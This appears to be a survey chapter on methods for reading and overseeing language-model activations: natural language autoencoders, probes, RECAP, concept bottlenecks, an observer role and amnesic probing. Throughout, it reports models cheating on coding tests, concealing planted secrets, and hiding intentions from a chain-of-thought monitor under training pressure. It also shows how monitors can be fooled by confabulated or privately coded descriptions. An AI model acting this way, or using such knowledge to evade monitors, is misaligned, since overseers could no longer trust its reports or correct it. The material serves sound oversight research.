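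If that explanation is right, using only the original model's activations avoids the problem just for things that later training adds. A goal that influenced the original model in every situation would be present in every training example, so an oracle could learn to overlook it in the same way. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one small model with planted words, so it is unknown whether this happens with real goals, and an auditor could not find out by asking the oracle.

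## Describing activations in text and checking them by reconstruction

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't require an auditor to think of the right question, and it can be trained without questions whose answers people already know. It consists of two language models that are trained together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the same information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic and used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Later work has mostly examined whether descriptions that allow accurate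 reconstruction are also true.

### Training the pair

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's word vector with the activation h, suitably scaled, and the verbalizer writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into a guess, AR(z). After scaling all target activations to length 1, the researchers train the pair to minimise

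loss = average over activations h of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

As a plain copy, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start". They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage the verbalizer was learning to imitate Claude's guesses, which were based on the text alone.

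The next stage trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards, and training makes the better ones in each group more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. Because the reconstruction loss doesn't require readable text, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its warm-start style. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

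The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

In the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the variance is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the variance is 1.0 and the average squared error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. As with maps between models, a concept that is rare in the training texts has little effect on this average.

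The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### What auditors found with it

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, they referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in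 its original language, and they later found such examples. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. An oracle asked that question might also have guessed a plausible answer from the question's wording.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. They had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into activations. They then added a multiple of the difference between these activations to the model's own activation at the line break. About half the time, the model ended the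 line with "mouse" or "house" instead, although some of the lines made little sense.

Adding a direction associated with "mouse" might just make the word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 mostly gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the activation affects the choice but could encode an instruction or a leaning towards certain outputs instead of a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model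 may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

A similar disagreement concerns whether models notice that people are testing them. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions showed signs of such awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation would change in the same way if it registered only artificial wording or benchmark formatting.

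NLAs have also recovered facts that experimenters planted. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of these models. NLAs also helped automated auditors find a motive that researchers had planted in a model.

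### How a false description can reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction in NLAs shows only that a description identifies an activation. A false description can do that too, just as a cloakroom ticket can identify a coat without describing it.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network has the activation (1, 0) when a diamond is safe and (0, 1) when a thief has taken it. The verbalizer writes "stolen" for the first and "safe" for the second, and the reconstructor has learned to turn each word back into the activation it came from. The FVE is exactly 1, yet every description is false. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally that any consistent relabelling of the verbalizer's texts that keeps different texts distinct leaves the score unchanged if the reconstructor first undoes the relabelling. Even a perfect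 reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that the descriptions are true when taken at face value.

The warm start teaches both models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense, which makes a complete reversal of meaning unlikely. In one experiment, the researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one from ordinary summaries and one without this protection, from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. Another model then judged whether the claims in the resulting descriptions were plausible given the text.

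| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but more than 99% of the claims from the false start remained implausible. It also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. (This was a small model with limited training data. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes held up, though only 24% of claims about details did.)

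One reason may be that the false descriptions were partly true. The last passage of a description usually concerns the last token of the text, and Claude nearly always quoted that token correctly, even when told to make everything up. Another NLA that started from only these last passages reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could learn to use.

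Reinforcement learning removed some kinds of bad text. When the researchers added to each of Claude's summaries a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer learned to copy it, then dropped it within the first 100 of 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes uses up limited space and doesn't help distinguish one activation from another. Training for reconstruction therefore discourages useless statements, but it can still reward a false statement that helps reconstruct the activation.

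### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims the reconstructor was using. For each claim c in a description z, a language model changed that claim to a false alternative and left the rest alone, for instance by replacing one person's name with another. The reconstructor's dependence on the claim is

dependence(c) = score(z) − score(z with c changed)

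where the score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Careful editing matters here. One language model that Dingeto tried often rewrote surrounding text as well, which made the apparent dependence about seven times too high. The model used for the main results made a valid edit 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from Anthropic's publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 in only 4.2% of cases, by more than 0.05 in 2.1%, and by more than 0.10 in 1.6%.

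These figures are lower bounds, because altering a fact in the description may barely change the reconstruction even when the activation contains that fact. In a related check with a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score identified the topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. A description may also give the same information in several places, so that changing one of them has little effect.

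Changing whole descriptions shows what the score does depend on.

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor depends on the content of the description, but mostly on its general meaning. Probes suggest why, since at a single token position they were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as the text's general subject. The verbalizer may therefore be adding many details that were never in the activation, because it learned from summaries full of specifics.

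### Private codes

In the diamond example, the two models shared a code that would mislead anyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a code in which "market" stands for "forest" could survive translation, since "market" would just become "marché".

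Dingeto found codes of this second kind in a synthetic test. The target models were small networks trained on stories made from templates, so the correct content of every activation was known exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", and the reconstruction scored 0.94. The reconstructor was relying on the two false words, since changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name lowered it by only 0.01.

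All five runs of the standard training method produced such codes. They may arise because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer happens to write "market" more often for forest stories, the reconstructor learns the association, and the verbalizer then earns a higher reward for writing "market" for those stories again.

To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer. For the parts of the story where codes had appeared, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The new reconstructor still relied on true claims. Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself so that chosen facts stay readable.

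Denamganaï tried a similar exchange with two NLAs that Anthropic had released and got mixed results. An outside reconstructor did as well as the original on descriptions from Qwen's NLA, but worse than the original on descriptions from Gemma's. So private conventions can occur outside synthetic tests, but they don't explain why the descriptions from Qwen's NLA contain so many false claims.

### Better reconstruction, more confabulation

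Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat throughout training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found a worse trend. As training progressed, an index combining the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults rose along with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released. In each, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims that a judge could check. This figure excludes claims about the model's hidden reasoning, which cannot be checked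 against the text.

The same descriptions were informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong and can misinform a person reading them. They can still help a reconstructor, because they indicate that the text is about to give a person's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the right one.

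Lek and colleagues also found that the reward doesn't credit a description for narrowing the possibilities if their average stays the same, because the reconstructor must make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no description, guessing (1, 0) gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. The description "horizontal" leaves only the first two possibilities, but the same guess then gives errors of 0 and 4, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better in either case, so the reward doesn't increase even though the description halves the number of possibilities.

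Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), the original could easily have been (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1). The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise, summed over many noise levels. This reward is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the activation given the description, up to a term that doesn't depend on the description.

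| Target model and training method | Unsupported claims | Writing faults per description | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
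| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation without making the descriptions much less informative, but well over half of the claims it produced were still unsupported. Its reward doesn't measure whether a statement is true. The diamond code would earn the full reward under Flow-NLA too, since a reconstructor that can decode it can use it to remove noise. Lek and colleagues also relied on automated judges, and caution that other differences between the runs may account for part of the improvement.

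A more direct approach is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model judge each description against the source text and sampled continuations of it, then added its score to the reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became less common mainly because the descriptions became vague. When they did it only for a final 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and the descriptions stayed nearly as specific as before. But they told the judge to ignore claims that nobody could check, including those about the model's inner state, so auditors must rely on accuracy about the text carrying over to those claims.

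### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for themes rather than take single claims at face value, and to confirm findings by other means before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, because they found that such claims were more often true.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that result. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, rather than that it had planned to deceive.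 A separate method, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had computed the answer beforehand.

Denamganaï found evidence that themes are the more reliable part of the descriptions. Language models and other automatic readers had to choose the true account of a conversation from a set of candidates. On the scoring scale, 0% was the result with mismatched evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. When the false candidates described other conversations, readers using the descriptions of Qwen's activations scored 58–74%. When the false candidates changed only one or two details of the true account, a language model using the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

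This limits what the advice can achieve, since someone who has the conversation can usually find its themes by reading it. NLAs are most valuable for information that a reader of the text would miss, but the evidence that they provide it is mixed. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the descriptions contained information it had failed to report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than that from the text alone, which suggests that a stronger model reading the text could sometimes replace the NLA.

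Denamganaï tested whether descriptions would show that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the conversation didn't reveal. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers who relied on them recovered little of the information. Longer training may not help. Bazzani and Mossing found that after about the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. If a detail contributes little to rebuilding the activation, the verbalizer can score higher by using the space for something else.

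Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the value of repetition only for claims about the input text, where they could check the answers. The same verbalizer describes every token, so a bias from its training could produce the same false claim many times. Repeated references to a hidden motive are a reason to investigate, but confirming the motive requires evidence from outside the NLA, such as the faulty training examples in the language-switching case.

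## Training the model so that answers stay readable

The methods so far leave the trained network unchanged and search for a conversion that makes its activations easier to read. A developer who controls the training can instead train the network so that a simple reader works directly on its activations. This may make the network worse at its main task, and the developer usually has to decide in advance which questions people will want answered.

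### Concept bottlenecks

The strictest approach makes the network answer the questions before it does anything else. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that predict a list of named concepts ĉ from the input x, then predict the output ŷ from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, for example, first estimates things that a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs. Training g requires examples labelled with every concept. When g and f learn together, training minimises

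loss(ŷ, y) + λ × (sum over concepts of loss(ĉₖ, cₖ))

where λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the output.

A person can check whether the network found a bone spur by looking at one number, and correcting that number affects the output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which builds synthetic tests for such networks, gives the example of a detector that reports dots on unmarked skin. The user sets "dots" to 0, and f uses the corrected value. On the knee X-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

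The main drawback is that a true bottleneck can't use information outside the list, such as a sign that partly determines the grade but that nobody thought to include. The step from concepts to output, f, can also reduce accuracy. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* that f usually either stays opaque or becomes simple enough to follow but predicts less well. They keep an accurate f and approximate it with small decision trees over yes-or-no concepts. The trees show which concepts a prediction depended on, so an expert with little time knows which ones to check.

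Joint training can recover some of the lost accuracy through an unwelcome effect called leakage. Suppose a bird's species depends on whether it has striped wings and a hooked beak, but the concept list includes only stripes. The network could learn to output 0.9 for a striped bird with a hooked beak and 0.8 for a striped bird with a straight one. A person would read both values as "striped", and both give a low concept loss, but f can infer the beak shape by checking whether the value is above 0.85. Someone who corrects 0.8 to 1 then unknowingly changes the beak shape that f infers. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but the network would lose the extra accuracy again.

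Koh and colleagues found that correcting the predicted concepts substantially improved the output, except in a control model whose joint training heavily favoured the output over the concepts. This exception is what we would expect from leakage. They also found that models with similar accuracy on both concepts and output could respond quite differently to corrections, so high concept accuracy is not enough to show that a bottleneck works as intended.

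Later versions loosen the fixed list. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, and a text classifier identifies what is in the picture from the caption alone. Adding one concept to the captions raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong. But the added concept came from the correct class, so the test shows that the classifier responds to the caption, not that a person who doesn't know the answer could correct the classifier's mistakes. Researchers have also built bottlenecks into language models, where a fixed list is more limiting because text can be about anything.

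### Letting the model keep its own code

An older proposal is to train a translator along with the model, on the assumption that efficient representations will contain concepts people don't understand. An encoder E turns a picture or message x into a compact code z, and a decoder D turns z back into a picture or message. A person compares x with the copy, D(E(x)), and rates the copy's quality. Training on these ratings, with a limit on the size of z, produces a code that keeps what the person cares about, although the person never looks at z.

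People can then supervise work done in the code. Suppose they want the model to change a winter scene to summer, and F is a way of doing this to ordinary pictures. The model needs an equivalent operation f on codes. For a code z, a correct result is

f(z) = E(F(D(z)))

which means decoding the picture, changing the season and encoding the result. Alternatively, a person can look at D(z) and D(f(z)) and rate the change directly.

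A single symbol in an efficient code might take many paragraphs of English to explain. The proposal therefore builds codes in levels, each with its own model. If a symbol at one level unpacks into as many as 1,000 symbols at the level below, it could unpack into a million two levels down, which is more than anyone could read. To oversee a new model, a person would use many copies of the model from the level below, each handling a small part of the message.

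It is unclear whether this could work in practice, and good ratings don't guarantee that D shows everything f uses. Suppose z contains both v, whether the footage shows the diamond, and s, whether the diamond is really in the vault. If D translates only v into a picture, people will approve of the copies, but f can still use s. A tight limit on the size of z discourages this only if s doesn't help the model.

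In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, a method that requires no labels or translator. These were small language models with most of the weights held at zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. For a simple task, the researchers then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. One task was to close a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining network, one unit detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and an attention step carried that information to the end of the string. Sparser weights made the network easier to follow but worse at predicting text. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not found a way to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

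### Training with probes attached

RECAP, the method that Dingeto proposes as a remedy for false descriptions from NLAs, leaves the network's structure alone. It attaches linear heads, which are probes that learn at the same time as the network, and minimises

L_LM(θ) + w × L_heads(φ, h(θ), y)

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, θ the network's weights, φ the heads' weights, h(θ) the activations at a chosen layer, and y the facts that should stay readable. An ordinary probe can change only φ. Here the second term also changes θ, so the network learns to arrange its activations in a way that suits a linear reader.

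It matters that y comes from outside the network. Dingeto also tried training a network to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This removed readable content at every strength tested, and new probes couldn't recover it, but the network predicted text as well as before. Suppose an activation is (1, 0.5) and its reconstruction captures only the first number, giving (1, 0). The easiest way to reduce the difference is to shrink the 0.5 to 0, which deletes whatever it encoded.

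The first tests of RECAP used small networks trained on template stories. In all five runs, new probes read the chosen facts perfectly, and the text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). New verbalizers stated those facts correctly, and the private codes found in every ordinary run did not appear.

Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. The heads had to identify which words from a fixed list had occurred in the last 64 tokens and which word stood eight tokens back. Heads that train with a network might adapt to it in ways that other probes can't use, so all the scores come from new probes.

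| Words to keep readable | Weight w | Added loss (nats) | AUROC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An extra 0.010 nats means the model is about 1% more uncertain about the next token, an increase too small to distinguish from zero in this measurement. For 512 words, the increase is 15–22%, though the heads also had ten times as much weight in those runs.

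"Balanced" refers to a correction for rare words. Without it, the heads for 512 words reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes showed no improvement in readability. The training loss alone would have suggested that the method had worked. Even when the method did work, words outside the list were no easier to read than in a model trained without RECAP.

RECAP helped verbalizers less than probes. When the verbalizer described Pythia's activations, 44% of the words it said were in the text actually appeared there, compared with 6% without RECAP. A probe that found the same share of the words present would have been right about 80% of the time. A larger model, more reconstruction training and a direct reward for true statements all failed to close the gap.

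A probe can therefore check what a verbalizer writes. On the RECAP-trained model, it ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the ordinary model. Dingeto then replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, each time choosing the false word that gave the best reconstruction score. The probe still scored 0.952 on the RECAP-trained model but fell to chance (0.508) on the ordinary model.

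So far the method has been useful mainly as a demonstration, because anyone can search a text for the words it contains. For a question such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, y would have to come from people's labels. If those labels are wrong whenever the footage is misleading, the heads will reward the network for making the camera's view easy to read, and the problem of the human simulator will remain unsolved. RECAP would help most with facts that developers can establish during training but overseers can't see later, such as an instruction the developers placed in a prompt and then hid.

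### Probes that go out of date

Developers often keep training a model after someone has fitted a probe to it. Dingeto found that probes fitted to the small story networks dropped to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, but training had moved it. Developers can repair a probe by running the old and new versions of the network on the same inputs and fitting a linear map, with an offset, from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe can then read the mapped activations. This is the same regression used to map one model's space into another's, and it needs no labels. With about 7,000 pairs of activations, it restored full accuracy in all nine cases, including some where the two networks were trained separately from different random starting points. A rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so training had also stretched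 or skewed the activations. Dingeto cites 2026 work by Duan which found that probes decayed, and could be repaired, in the same way in models with 2 billion and 7 billion weights.

The repair requires a copy of the old network, and it works only if the new activations still contain the information in linear form. Further training can remove that linear form for content that RECAP made readable. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the heads, the AUROC of new probes fell from above 0.98 to about 0.84 within 250 steps and about 0.80 after 2,000, close to the level of a model that never had heads. Remapping would not restore the lost readability. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC at 0.85–0.90. Developers who want readable activations in the finished model would therefore have to keep the heads through all later training stages.

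### A second voice in the same model

Probes and heads answer fixed questions, whereas *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) trains the model to answer any question about its own behaviour. Chat models already distinguish between roles such as "user" and "assistant", and the paper adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same weights as the assistant and can access the activations behind the assistant's replies, but it describes the assistant in the third person. The assistant never sees the questions put to the observer or the observer's answers. Because the roles are separate, training can reward the observer for accuracy alone, while the assistant must also be helpful and polite.

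The researchers trained the observer on about 50,000 examples. In half of them, it received a user's request and had to predict something about the reply, such as its opening words. Another model had written the correct answer after reading five real replies. In the other half, as in LatentQA, the assistant had followed an instruction that was hidden from the observer, and the observer had to answer questions about the reply. To keep the assistant's behaviour from drifting, the researchers alternated this with training that pulled its replies back towards the original model's.

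The observer was tested on five kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training data. Many of the correct answers used for scoring came from running the assistant again. For example, flattery was checked by asking the assistant the same question without the user's opinion and seeing whether its answer changed. The observer's mean AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle, 0.828 for a larger model that read the transcript, and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Training the assistant to report on itself with the same data, but without a separate role, gave 0.877.

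The closest competitor was an assistant that had been fine-tuned to be honest and also received a prompt asking for honesty.

| What the reader had to detect | Observer | Honesty training and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's moral opinion | 0.863 | 0.868 |
| Wrong answers given because a request sounds harmful | 0.814 | 0.835 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| False claims to be human or to have run code | 0.984 | 0.984 |
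| Estimates swayed by the model's values | 0.890 | 0.767 |
| Mean | 0.907 | 0.884 |

The observer's lead comes entirely from the last test. In one example, the assistant estimates how many black spots there are on all the world's giraffes. The observer has to say whether the estimates would shift if any figure above a threshold meant a donation to a bad cause. They shift downwards. Answering requires predicting what the assistant would do in another situation, and half of the observer's training was predicting the assistant's behaviour.

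The researchers attribute part of the observer's success to its access to the assistant's computation, because two larger outside models they trained on the same data both had a mean AUROC below 0.7. But the larger model that only read transcripts, with no such training, scored 0.828, so the two outside models may have been worse monitors. On a separate test of predicting features of a reply from the user's message alone, the activation oracle was right 71% of the time and the observer 63%.

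A further stage of training let the observer reason before answering. The observer received a description of a change to a prompt and gave a probability p that the assistant would then behave in a certain way. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y was the measured rate of that behavior. If the true rate is 0.2, an answer of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.99 and an answer of 0.9 gets 0.51, so the observer does best by giving its best estimate. This training raised its AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, still below its AUROC when it answered without reasoning. The researchers suspect that a percentage written in words is too coarse a score.

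Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor with every other method. The score for questioning the assistant directly rose most, from 0.776 to 0.892. The cause is unknown. The assistant may have learned to report accurately, as the observer did, or its activations may have become easier to read.

The rewards depend only on the assistant's outputs, so the observer may have learned to predict the assistant from the outside, without reporting anything hidden in its activations. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. They used one model and did not try the observer on model organisms, a test that would show whether it can report a goal the assistant conceals. Because the observer and the assistant share weights, training that gave the assistant a bad goal might also affect the observer.

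### When training changes only what people see

With any of these methods, a model under pressure to look a certain way may change only its appearance. The best evidence comes from written reasoning, because it was the first readable channel that developers could train on. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward could make models both more capable and better aligned, as long as the pressure stayed low. Under more pressure, models learned to hide their intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that paper, concludes that developers should never train on the channel they use to detect misbehaviour.

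Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that broke this rule by putting direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

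If the number of cheats grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Cheats the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in such talk. The run under pressure was not used in any released model.

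The training pressure in Google's run made the model less likely to mention cheating even when it had cheated. RECAP's heads and the observer are instead scored on accuracy, so hiding a fact lowers their score. The risk that the model hides facts returns if developers use what they read to correct it. Suppose a network stores a fact twice, as r in the direction that a probe reads and as u in the direction that the network's later layers use. RECAP's loss depends only on r, and normally nothing makes r and u differ. A penalty whenever the probe detects deception would make them differ, because changing r alone is enough to avoid the penalty. For the same reason, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

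The two copies could also differ without any such penalty, because RECAP never requires the later layers to use the readable copy. When Dingeto altered the activations at the layer where the heads had made the chosen words readable, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

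## Testing whether the model uses what a reader finds

A reader can correctly report information in an activation that the rest of the network doesn't use, as seems to have happened with RECAP. This matters when explaining why a model refused a request, predicting what it would do if it believed something else, or trying to change its behaviour by editing an activation.

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers either erase it from the activation or replace its value with the value from another input.

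### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT uses grammar to predict words. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction w that the probe had found from every activation. If w has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w·h) w

which makes w·h′ equal to 0. They fitted another probe to the new activations, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they passed the activations to BERT's word-prediction step. Before any erasure, this step was right about 94% of the time, because in this test BERT could see the word it had to predict.

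Removing directions can damage the model regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The last column of the table comes from a later test of the same model in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025).

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions | After erasure with LEACE |
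|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | not tested |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | not tested |

In tests by Elazar and colleagues, a probe detected whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information didn't hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy didn't predict how much erasing a property mattered.

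The large drops are harder to interpret. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, which leaves little of the activation. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the procedure on three of the properties, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases. They also tried methods that alter the activations less, including one from *LEACE* (2023), which removes everything a linear probe could learn about a property by making a small change to the activations, computed in one step. Erasing any of the three properties with LEACE lowered accuracy more than the random control, which had little effect. BERT therefore seems to use all three, but erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by about 4 points instead of 32.

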